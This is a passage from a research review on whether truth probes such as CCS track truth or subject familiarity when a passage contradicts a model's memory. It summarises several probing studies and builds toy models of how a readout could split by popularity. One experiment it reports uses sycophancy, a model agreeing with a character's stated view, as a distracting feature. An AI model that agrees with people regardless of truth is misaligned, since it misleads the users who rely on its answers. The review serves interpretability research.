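The study comes closest to testing rare real subjects in an exploratory analysis of the facts that the models and probes stopped treating as true. Dies and colleagues grouped these facts by their activations and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to describe what each group had in common. Rare or archaic words, such as "ptomaine", were a theme in 19 of the 21 models, and little-known places, such as Reggane in Algeria, were a theme in six. But Claude's instructions listed rarity and familiarity among the patterns to look for, and the study didn't count how often these words appear in training text. Ambiguity was another common theme, as with Lima in Ohio, and it could make even a well-known fact fragile.

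### A stability score for each belief

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced relabelling with a score for each individual belief. A labelled probe first gives every statement a probability of being true, false or neither, and a statement counts as a belief if "true" gets the highest probability. The researchers then combine each belief P with every other statement x that the probe didn't classify as false. They write "Given x, P" and use a second probe to estimate the probability of P in that context. The stability of P is

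γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. If there are 200 such statements and P stays above the threshold after 176 of them, its stability is 0.88.

The paper gives the example of a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its probability suggests. Many beliefs about obscure facts might be fragile in the same way, since a model that favors Ghent as Durrow's birthplace may still treat Porto as plausible.

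But the score isn't designed to measure resistance to contradiction. If the probe classifies "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon" as false, that statement never becomes one of the x's for Curie, even though it is what the contradicting passage claims.

The researchers calculated the score for 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for word meanings. City facts may be more familiar to the models, but they are also more clear-cut, and the experiment didn't measure the popularity of individual facts. It also had no fictional statements, so the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar invented material can't be repeated with it. The scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated, and a different method pushed most of them close to 1.

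The study distinguishes a belief's stability from the model's confidence in it. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability (R² between 0.39 and 0.47 for the typical model). Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across different models. This pattern could come from something the models share, such as how common a fact is in training text, or from the wording of the statements or the probing method.

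Dies and colleagues also paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge the model three times about each. The less stable belief's probability moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The effects were small, with medians of 1 to 3 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations. This is some evidence that a model can respond differently to pressure on two facts even when a readout gives them the same probability, but the experiment doesn't show that familiarity causes the difference.

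### Wrong answers about famous subjects

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer stronger evidence in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, because they sorted real questions by how much the model relied on what it had learned about the subject. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences without any supporting passage. They then divided the wrong answers into two groups, using Barack Obama and a little-known woman named Brenda Johnston as examples.

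A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace is wrong, but it is drawing on a real link, since Obama lived and worked there for years. The paper calls this an associated hallucination. A model that gives Portland as Johnston's birthplace may just be outputting a plausible city, which the paper calls an unassociated hallucination.

To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

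They also divided the subjects into three bands by Wikipedia page views. These are Llama's results for the lowest and highest bands:

| Popularity band | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

As subjects become more popular, the model makes fewer errors, but the share that come from real associations ("associated errors") rises from about 1% in the lowest popularity band to 29% in the highest.

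Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The activations for the subject's name were about equally large for both, but up to 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. By layer 25 of 32, the last-token activations for correct answers and associated errors varied widely from one question to the next (average cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means pointing in the same direction). Those for unassociated errors stayed more alike (about 0.5), apparently because the model had added less information about each subject.

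The researchers defined the groups in a way that guarantees some similarity in how attention behaves. The measurements at the subject's name and the last token are better evidence because the definition doesn't use them directly.

The researchers then tested whether five readouts could separate correct answers from each type of error. Three were probes, which they fitted with labels separately for each error type. The other two, the probability of the answer and the subject's page views, are single numbers that need no fitting. The table gives the AUROC for Llama, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

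| Readout | Correct answers vs associated errors | Correct answers vs unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they separated correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A high score on that comparison therefore doesn't show that a readout has detected truth. Page views and answer probability were useless for separating correct answers from associated errors, and even probes fitted specifically for that task did only moderately well. The results for Mistral were similar.

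Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. It then declined 82% of new questions with unassociated errors, but it also declined 28% of the questions with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so what it had learned to detect didn't separate the last two groups.

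The paper's title says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. This fits the results better than a claim that they contain no information about truth, because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. Both models are also small by current standards, and larger ones might represent the difference more clearly.

### Recognising a subject or judging a claim

These results suggest how a readout could come to measure something like "I recognise this subject" instead of "this is true". Suppose one readout measures only whether the model recognises the subject, and another measures only whether the claim is true. They would score the following claims about birthplaces differently:

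| Claim | Recognition readout | Truth readout |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw (true) | High | High |
| Curie was born in Paris (false, but she lived there) | High | Low |
| Durrow was born in Ghent (true) | Low | High |
| Durrow was born in Bruges (false) | Low | Low |

If a dataset consists mostly of correct answers about famous subjects and wrong answers about obscure ones, a probe can do well by detecting either truth or fame, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. A model's own answers to factual questions tend to produce such a dataset, because models are more often right about famous subjects.

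The shortcut can work very well. A readout that scored every correct answer and every associated error as true, and every unassociated error as false, would be right about 89% of Llama's answers in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues. Its accuracy would be 99% in the lowest popularity band and 86% in the highest, so its mistakes would mostly concern famous subjects.

A readout like this might still be following the model's memory. "Chicago" is the model's memory answer for Obama's birthplace, so a readout designed to report memory answers should score it as true even though it is wrong. "Portland" is also a memory answer, in that the model gives it without a passage, but the probes easily separated answers like it from correct ones. The probes therefore seem to respond to how strongly the model recalls an answer, which would make them favour memory answers more for well-known subjects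 than for obscure ones. The experiment had no passages, so it doesn't show that the probes would favour a passage's answer for obscure subjects.

### Text likelihood as a rival to truth

Researchers had a similar worry before these studies, that a probe might be detecting likely text rather than truth, because models often give true sentences a higher probability than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this on Llama-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*.

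They used negation to separate truth from likelihood. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and probability in Llama-2-70B was 0.85. For negated statements it was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. The correlations were stronger for statements translating Spanish words, at 0.95 for ordinary statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

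Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to nonfactual text, labeled by whether the last token was the most likely or the hundredth most likely. These likelihood probes classified the Spanish translations well but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be less likely. Probes fitted on true and false statements worked across a wider range of topics, especially in the larger models. This is good evidence that the models represented something about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

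However, one result from the same paper is harder to explain. The researchers added a direction to Llama-2-13B's activations to make it judge false translations true. A mass-mean direction fitted on likely and unlikely text moved the model's judgement 70% of the way to the level for true statements, almost as far as the 77% for one fitted on true and false statements about cities. The strong link between truth and likelihood in the translations may explain this, but Marks and Tegmark left the question open.

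They also suggested that some models might represent "close association", as between Beijing and China, before they represent truth in general. Negated statements also help distinguish the two, since Beijing and China are just as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China". But they used simple, uncontroversial facts, and acknowledged that they couldn't separate truth from features such as "commonly believed".

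Later results from Cheang and colleagues cover the harder case of wrong answers that the model strongly associates with the subject. For these, the answer's probability did no better than guessing in either model, while the best probes trained on labels did somewhat better. This agrees with the earlier finding that activations contain information beyond the answer's likelihood, but that information is much less reliable when the false claim is familiar.

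The likelihood of an answer is a label-free readout, so its dependence on familiarity doesn't come from labels. CCS is less exposed to the simplest version of this problem because both halves of a contrast pair about Curie name the same person and the same city. A feature that only reflects Curie's fame would raise both probabilities together, which the CCS loss penalises. However, the likelihood of "Yes" or "No" after the question can still distinguish the two halves. Marks and Tegmark fitted CCS on pairs of statements and their negations, and in the larger models it carried over to new topics about as well as the labelled probes did. They didn't separate well-known cities from obscure ones, so their results don't show whether CCS works equally well for both.

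## Why might a label-free truth readout split by popularity?

A label-free truth readout could follow memory for famous subjects and the passage for obscure ones because its objective doesn't prevent this. CCS gives this mixed labelling the same loss as always following memory or always following the passage, so the outcome depends on which features stand out in the model's activations. Those activations seem to carry signals from both memory and the passage, and a readout that adds the two would split under some conditions. This is inferred from how the methods work, and no published experiment appears to have applied a label-free readout to contradicting passages about both famous and obscure subjects.

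Recent tests of CCS have varied factors other than popularity. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran it on 16 models with pairs of harmful and harmless statements, and checked whether its scores reversed when a statement's meaning was reversed. Their study used no passages.

The closest evidence on popularity comes from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, in which Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) fitted labelled probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models. They blocked the model's attention to the key words of the question, such as the subject's name, and checked whether the probe's verdict changed. On PopQA, the verdicts that changed tended to concern popular subjects, while those that stayed the same tended to concern obscure ones. Most of the unchanged verdicts also stayed the same when the researchers deleted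 the question and gave the model only its own answer.

So a single probe can use different information for famous and obscure subjects. But the prompts contained no passages, and the result doesn't clearly predict a popularity split. A readout that judges "Ghent" from the answer text alone would follow neither Durrow's biography nor the model's memory of Durrow.

### Swapping probabilities leaves the loss unchanged

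The CCS loss for one contrast pair is

(1 − p(x+) − p(x−))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

Swapping p(x+) and p(x−) changes neither their sum nor the smaller of the two, so the loss stays the same. But the swap reverses the verdict. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the pair's score drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

The total loss is an average over pairs, so swapping any subset of them doesn't change it. In the table, the questions are whether Curie was born in Warsaw and whether Durrow was born in Ghent, each posed after the contradicting biography.

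| Labelling | Curie: p(x+), p(x−) | Durrow: p(x+), p(x−) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for both | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Passage for both | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Memory for Curie, passage for Durrow | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Passage for Curie, memory for Durrow | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |

With 100 pairs there are 2^100 such labellings, all with the same loss. Reversing the sign of the whole readout is the special case of swapping every pair. A few labels can determine the overall sign, but they don't rule out a split. For example, if all the labels concern famous subjects, we can't use them to tell which source the readout follows for obscure ones.

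Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by following any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. If p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, the consistency term is (1 − h − (1 − h))² = 0 and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, so the loss is zero. The probe's score for each question is then exactly h. One such rule is to follow memory if the subject is famous and the passage otherwise.

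Burns and colleagues justified CCS by arguing that few features of a model other than truth would have the consistency that the loss rewards. The theorem undercuts that argument because every yes-or-no property of the questions can be written in a form that has this consistency.

A second theorem shows that any existing probe can be changed so that its verdicts match any rule, again without changing the loss. The proof replaces both probabilities in a pair with one minus their value instead of swapping them. This can slightly change the original loss, because its confidence term measures how close the smaller probability is to 0 and ignores how close the larger one is to 1. For example, a pair at (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05, but (0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a corrected confidence term, the square of the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 −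 p(x−). The swap in the table leaves the loss unchanged with either version.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems show that a splitting probe exists if the probe can be any function, but CCS fits only linear ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every labelling, or that training would find the splitting probe.

For a linear probe, the verdict on a pair depends only on the sign of w·(x+ − x−), because the constant b adds equally to both halves. A split therefore requires a direction w along which the difference between "Yes" and "No" gives the answer from memory for Curie and the answer from the passage for Durrow.

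This requirement is easy to meet on the pairs used for fitting. An activation has several thousand numbers, so with a few hundred pairs, almost any labelling can usually be produced by some direction. The split will carry over to new pairs only if the activations contain a feature that behaves this way across many famous and obscure subjects.

When several directions give a low loss, training tends to find the one along which the activations differ most, which researchers call the most prominent or salient feature. Subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations removes the most obvious such feature, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

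### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds when the prompts contain another prominent feature. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ran each method from 50 random starts. In one experiment, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative, and they ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed".

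The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the words added. The main-axis method and a clustering method mostly sorted the prompts by the random word, and many of the CCS runs did so perfectly.

A probe can separate examples by their random word even though both halves of a contrast pair end in the same one. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both halves the same probability and have a high loss, so it has to respond to a combination, giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves this combination in place. A feature for fame could enter a CCS readout in the same way, even though both halves of a pair about Curie name Curie.

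In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character presented as an expert on film reviews. CCS and the other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the sentiment of the review poorly. This took only one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla, but several with T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model.

This resembles a contradicting passage, because the prompt states an answer and the readout follows it. But the competing answer came from the review, which was also in the prompt, rather than from memory. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the readout may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. After the Lisbon biography, a readout could similarly favour "Lisbon" because the name appears twice.

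The third experiment produced a split between topics. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and half the texts were about companies. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while doing well on the other topics. The runs differed only in their random starting points.

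This is the best evidence that one linear CCS probe can follow one source for some subjects and another source for the rest. But it is far from the Curie and Durrow case, because the prompt stated the rule about companies, while no biography includes a rule for treating famous people differently. The effect also depended on the method and the model, since the main-axis and clustering methods stayed accurate on companies, and so did T5-FLAN-XXL.

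### The 2026 tests of prominent features

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic features. For one dataset, they paired a correct solution to a school maths problem with an incorrect one, then added a feature to one of the two at random. In the version meant to resemble sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with people), the prompt indicated that a character agreed with that solution. In other versions, the solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

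The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and the change of tense by at most 2. The researchers suggest that agreement is simply the most prominent of the three to the model, Llama 3.1 8B.

They also used statements from a fact-checking website, labelled separately for correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's output mostly matched the political labels. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method's output still matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. The exceptions were readouts that combined many of the axes along which the contrast pairs varied. In a third dataset, most methods picked up a comment's toxicity at least as much as its sexual explicitness, even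 when the prompt asked about explicitness.

Using labels from an easy task, judging which of two numbers was larger, didn't solve the problem. A probe fitted on those labels also tracked political leaning more than correctness. Combining the labels with the CCS loss helped in some tests but not reliably. Cluster-norm, which groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately, didn't change the overall conclusions either.

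The experiments show that a question in the prompt has limited control over what a label-free method finds, so asking "Is this true according to the passage?" may not be enough to make the readout follow the passage. None of the features was popularity, so the experiments don't measure how prominent popularity is compared with truth.

Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. Ideally, a readout would score these near the middle, but the label-free methods spread their scores almost as widely on value judgements as on maths. A readout that strongly favours "Porto" for an obscure subject like Durrow may therefore not show that the model has any view on the matter.

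### Does searching for predictable labels avoid the problem?

The search method from Wen and colleagues, called internal coherence maximisation, doesn't use the CCS loss. For claims x with labels y, it looks for the labels that maximise

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can guess each label after seeing all the others as examples. The number α sets how much this counts relative to the penalty for contradictions, such as labelling both "Warsaw" and "Lisbon" as true for Curie's birthplace. Without the penalty, the search could score well by giving every claim the same label.

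Trying every set of labels would take too long. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape from poor early labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

The method works well on some tasks. On common misconceptions and maths solutions, Llama 3 models trained on its labels did as well as models trained on correct labels. The method reached 80% accuracy at guessing whether a blog post's author was male or female, compared with 60% for people.

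The labellings no longer tie exactly here, because swapping half the labels usually changes how predictable the rest are. But the penalty for contradictions doesn't favour memory or the passage. Calling Warsaw true and Lisbon false is as consistent as the reverse, and a split by popularity is consistent too. The search will choose the split if its labels are the most predictable to the model. The next table uses invented probabilities for 50 claims about famous subjects and 50 about obscure ones, with no contradictions and α = 1.

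| Labelling | Typical probability, famous | Typical probability, obscure | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory throughout | 0.95 | 0.60 | −28.1 |
| Passage throughout | 0.70 | 0.95 | −20.4 |
| Memory for famous, passage for obscure | 0.90 | 0.90 | −10.5 |

In this example the split scores highest because the model poorly predicts memory labels for facts it barely recalls and passage labels for facts it recalls well. If the split were harder to learn from examples, so that its probabilities were 0.75, its score would be −28.8 and following the passage throughout would score highest.

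Wen and colleagues showed that the method depends on prominence by testing it on a task they expected it to fail. They pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and used the method to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't depend on whether the poem mentions the sun.

In their main tests, Canavan and colleagues replaced the full search with a related method that needs less compute. It labels examples, puts those labels in the prompt, and repeats. Its labels also followed political leaning when the target was correctness, though it did better than the other methods on the comparison between toxic and sexually explicit comments. Methods of this kind therefore seem to share part of the weakness, but nobody has measured how the full search behaves on contradicting passages.

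### Memory and passage signals in the same activations

For a readout to mix memory and passage, the model has to keep some trace of both while it processes the question. The best evidence that it does comes from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025). Earlier work had divided attention heads into those that promote memory and those that promote context, but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* found that many heads do either, depending on the prompt.

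On questions about capitals, switching off one middle-layer head in Gemma-2b raised the probability of the context answer by 0.13 when a single sentence contradicted the model, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph did. Two of the four heads with the largest individual effects on the single-sentence prompts reversed in this way.

Li and colleagues could also restore memory answers that Gemma had almost stopped giving. After coherent paragraphs that contradicted the facts, Gemma gave the correct memory answer only 0.2% of the time, averaged across six kinds of fact. They ran the model once, saved the outputs of a few chosen heads, and added scaled copies of these in a second run on the same prompt. This raised the rate to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% without a contradiction. The memory answer was apparently still recoverable even when the model almost always gave the passage's answer.

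Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, offer weaker evidence from a different part of the model. They neutralised 12 neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5 that seem to restrain copying. Only 0.4% of memory answers then switched to the context answer, compared with 0.2% when they neutralised random neurons. In one case, the model's answer for Kentucky's official language changed from English to Japanese. Most of the change came from prompts where the model had originally given neither the memory answer nor the context answer.

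The two signals may also lie partly along different directions. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the 5% of directions in activation space that have the least direct effect on the model's next word. They shuffled this part of the activations between tokens in four layers of Qwen3-8B. On one set of contradicting passages, the model then preferred the context answer in 22% of cases, down from 88%. Its accuracy on questions without a passage barely changed. On cities, for example, it fell from 100% to 99%. Shuffling a comparable set of other directions harmed the model's recall from memory more than its use of context.

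The same change in Llama-3.1-8B only lowered the preference for context from 83% to 65%, so the separation varies between models. The separation is also incomplete, because when the shuffling weakened the context answer in Qwen, the memory answer gained no more than an unrelated answer of the same kind.

### A readout that adds both signals

If memory and passage both affect the direction that a readout uses, the simplest account of its score for the memory answer is

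score = a·m − b·k

Suppose the readout's score is a·m − b·k, where m is the strength of the memory, k is the strength of the passage, and a and b are the weights the readout gives them. A positive score marks the memory answer as true, and a negative score marks the context answer as true. The same readout can then split by memory strength even when the passage is equally strong for every fact. For example, with a = 1 and b·k = 3, a strong memory (m = 5) scores +2, so the readout follows memory, while a weak memory (m = 1) scores −2, so it follows the passage.

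The dividing line is m = b·k/a. If a and b are both positive, the readout splits when this value falls between the memory strengths of the obscure and famous subjects. The table keeps k at 3 and varies the weights.

| a | b | Curie (m = 5) | Durrow (m = 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2 | −2 | Split |
| 1 | 0 | +5 | +1 | Memory for both |
| 1 | 0.2 | +4.4 | +0.4 | Memory for both |
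| 1 | 2 | −1 | −5 | Passage for both |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | −3 | Passage for both |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 | Reversed split |

With these strengths, the split appears only if b/a is between 1/3 and 5/3. The last row is the first row with its sign reversed. If a and b have opposite signs, both terms move the readout in the same direction, so there is no split.

The equation has the same form as the updating model of answers, but a and b describe the readout instead of the model's output. The readout could therefore split even when the model's answers all follow the passage.

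Several results make addition plausible. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that models recall a fact through several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up, though it covers recall from memory on a small dataset. Li and colleagues built a toy transformer that can both recall facts and copy from the prompt, and worked out which answer it gives in a conflict. Memory wins if exp(C₂)·C₄ is greater than exp(C₁)·C₃, where C₂ and C₄ set the strength of recall and C₁ and C₃ the strength of copying. Taking logarithms turns this into a difference between a memory term and a copying term:

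(C₂ + ln C₄) − (C₁ + ln C₃) > 0

Kuleshova and colleagues use a score of the same kind to detect when a model departs from its source text. They compute it by subtracting a weighted measure of context use from a weighted measure of memory use. The score beat most rival detectors, but its memory term isn't a linear function of the activations, so a CCS probe couldn't reproduce it exactly.

What would set a and b in a label-free readout? Suppose that memory and passage act along two perpendicular directions, that half the subjects have m = 5 and half m = 1, and that k is always 3. Suppose also that half the questions name the memory answer and half name another answer. The main-axis method then picks the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most, and the arithmetic gives a different result for each kind of passage:

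| Passages used for fitting | a | b | Curie after a contradicting passage | Durrow after a contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with memory | 1 | 0.8 | +2.6 | −1.4 |
| Contradict memory | 1 | −0.8 | +7.4 | +3.4 |

When the passages used for fitting agree with memory, the memory and passage signals always point the same way, so the readout learns to add them. If a later passage contradicts memory, the two signals conflict and the readout follows the stronger one. When the passages used for fitting contradict memory, a statement that agrees with memory always disagrees with the passage. The readout treats these as one feature, so it follows memory for both subjects, or the passage for both if its sign is reversed.

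On this account, a split is more likely when researchers fit the readout on ordinary passages and then apply it to misleading ones. CCS would probably behave similarly, since Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with the main-axis method more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. But if the model combines memory and passage into a single direction before the readout is applied, fitting the readout can't change their relative weights, and a split could appear whichever passages researchers used to fit it.

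The wording of the questions can also produce a split without any passage signal. Suppose that every question contains the memory answer, as in "Is Marie Curie's birthplace Warsaw?", and that the readout responds only to memory, with a strength of 5 for Curie and 1 for Durrow. Subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations removes the average strength of 3 from every pair, leaving +2 for Curie and −2 for Durrow. The negative value would look like a preference for Porto, but it would only mean that the memory of Ghent is weaker than average. Using the memory answer in half the questions and the context answer in the other half avoids this problem.

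Canavan and colleagues ran a related test with maths solutions. Fitting only on incorrect solutions should have removed much of the information about truth, because every "Yes" version was then false. But CCS and the main-axis method still ranked new solutions at least as well as they did after a balanced fit. Fitting only on correct solutions made their rankings considerably worse.

### A readout of the coming answer

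A readout might instead track the answer the model would give. Each prompt in a contrast pair already contains "Yes" or "No", but the activation could reflect whether the model would have given that answer. This would satisfy the CCS loss, because the model's answer would match only one prompt in the pair. If the model's answers split by popularity, the readout would then split the same way.

On this account, the size of the split depends on the prompt. Most of the chat models Jeripity Venkata tested accepted nearly every passage they were simply shown, however famous the subject. In that case, a readout of the coming answer would follow the passage for both Curie and Durrow. It would differ between them only when answers vary with popularity, such as when the model has given its own answer first.

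The layer a readout uses should also matter. Fouilhé and colleagues used the model's own output step to convert each layer's activations into word probabilities, then compared the probabilities of the memory and context answers. In every model family, these probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. Truth readouts often work best around the middle layers, where the choice between the two answers may still be incomplete. But this technique detects answers only in the form the output step uses, and a probe might find the model's choice in another form at an earlier layer.

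In the experiments on role-play and false facts in the prompt, some readouts stayed close to memory while the model answered differently. This is evidence against this account as a general explanation, but none of those readouts was CCS.

### A readout of familiarity

Familiarity could produce a split because truth readouts already respond differently to well-known and little-known subjects. A readout might measure how well a claim fits the associations active in the model, rather than whether the claim is true. Training creates a strong association between Curie and Warsaw, which a single biography may not outweigh. It creates almost none between Durrow and Ghent, so a passage that has just linked Durrow with Porto could easily create a stronger one. The readout would then mark both Warsaw and Porto as true.

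A familiarity readout is hard to distinguish from the additive readout, with m standing for an association learned in training and k for one created by the passage. But its signal reflects association rather than truth, so it should also favour Paris as Curie's birthplace over a city with no connection to her, even though both answers are false.

A cruder version responds only to the subject's fame. As with "Banana" and "Shed", it would have to combine fame with the final word, giving a high probability to "Yes" for famous subjects and to "No" for obscure ones. This looks exactly like a popularity split if every question contains the memory answer. But if half of the questions contain the context answer instead, the readout also gives a high probability to "Yes" for the question of whether Curie came from Lisbon, and it matches memory only half the time.

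Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that a readout of this kind is possible. They trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether a probe's verdict depended on the question, as it tends to for popular subjects. On PopQA, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 in Llama-3-8B and 0.93 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Something closely related to familiarity is therefore easy to read from the activations, though a label-free method might not pick it up.

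### A fit dominated by the larger group

The mix of subjects could affect which direction CCS finds, because the CCS loss is an average over pairs. Suppose one direction gives pairs about famous subjects a loss of 0.01 but assigns 0.5 to both halves of each pair about an obscure subject, for a loss of 0.25. Another direction does the reverse. With 900 pairs about famous subjects and 100 about obscure ones, the average losses are 0.034 and 0.226, so minimizing the loss favors the first direction. If the numbers of pairs were swapped, it would favor the second.

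The readout would then be close to arbitrary for the smaller group, and might favour the passage, memory, or neither. Uneven group sizes alone therefore explain why a readout works for one group and fails for the other, but not why it would consistently follow the passage for obscure subjects.

They can do so in combination with the additive readout. In the earlier example of fitting on passages that agree with memory, equal groups gave b = 0.8 and a split. If 90% of the subjects are famous, b falls to 0.62 and the split remains, with Curie scoring +3.1 and Durrow −0.9 after contradicting passages. If only 10% are famous, b rises to 1.87 because memory varies less and the passage dominates. Curie then scores −0.6 and Durrow −4.6, so the readout follows the passage for both. Whether the same model appears to split by popularity could therefore depend on whose biographies the researchers collected.

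Farquhar and colleagues saw something like a dominant group in T5-11B, an older model. Half of their texts were about companies, and the rest covered 13 other topics. CCS did much better on companies than on the other topics, where its accuracy was about 60%. This was apparently because it had learned to tell companies from everything else. The gap appeared even when Alice answered every example correctly, so a difference between groups doesn't have to come from a conflict between two sources.

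## How could an experiment detect the split and find its cause?

An experimenter could detect a popularity split by asking the model about the same facts it already knows with no passage, with a passage that agrees, and with one that contradicts them. The readout is split if it follows the contradicting passage for obscure subjects but stays with memory for popular ones. To find the cause, the experimenter would also have to fit the readout in several ways and compare its outputs with the model's answers. Researchers have tested parts of this design and found several ways it could give misleading results.

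### Choosing the facts

The test needs facts the model knows, since otherwise there is no memory for the passage to conflict with. The experimenter asks the model about each fact in several wordings, without a passage, and keeps the fact only if every answer is correct.

A test for the popularity split needs to remove any fact that the model gets wrong even once. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) used a looser rule in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, counting an entity as known if any of three prompts produced its name, because they wanted to be sure that the model had no memory of the remaining entities.

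The wordings should include the yes-or-no form used for the contrast pairs, because a fact can be in the weights and still be unavailable in the wording the experiment uses. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model gave no correct answers when the request took the form of a list, but 94.8% were correct when the request was reworded to end in "is".

Enough obscure facts should pass this filter. Given the accuracy that Mallen and colleagues measured, 600 to 760 of the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions would remain before the check for consistency. The remaining facts may be unusual, though, because some will be easy to guess from the subject's name and others will appear in the training text more often than their page views suggest. The experimenter could count mentions directly by using a model with open training data, such as OLMo.

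The experimenter then sorts the facts by popularity and, separately, by prior confidence, measured as the log-odds of the memory answer over the passage's false answer. The most useful facts are popular ones with low prior confidence and obscure ones with high prior confidence. Resistance should be higher for the obscure facts if it depends on confidence, and higher for the popular facts if it depends on popularity.

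### Changing only the passage

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the context, which can be right, missing, wrong, or a mix of right and wrong. Any change in the model's score must come from the context. The same approach works for a readout. For Curie, the experimenter would test the readout with no passage, with a short biography that names Warsaw, and with the same biography naming Lisbon instead. An equally long biography of someone else would show how much adding any text moves the readout.

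Each version needs two contrast pairs, one for the claim that Curie was born in Warsaw and one for the claim that she was born in Lisbon. The readout follows memory if it gives Warsaw the higher score. Testing both claims also shows whether the readout marks both as true, or neither.

In a separate run, the model answers the open question, and the experimenter records whether it gives the memory answer, the context answer or neither. Tighidet and colleagues used these three categories with passages built to contradict each model's own answers. How the "neither" replies are counted can affect the conclusion. Jeripity Venkata analysed them in four ways: leaving them out, making them a third category, counting them as memory and counting them as context. Four models showed a popularity gradient in all four analyses, but Gemini's was statistically significant in only two.

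### Measuring the interaction

The table shows invented results for one readout, as the share of facts on which it agrees with memory.

| | Popular facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 95% | 80% |
| Contradicting passage | 85% | 30% |
| Drop | 10 points | 50 points |

The measure of interest is the difference between the two drops, which statisticians call an interaction:

(80 − 30) − (95 − 85) = 40 points

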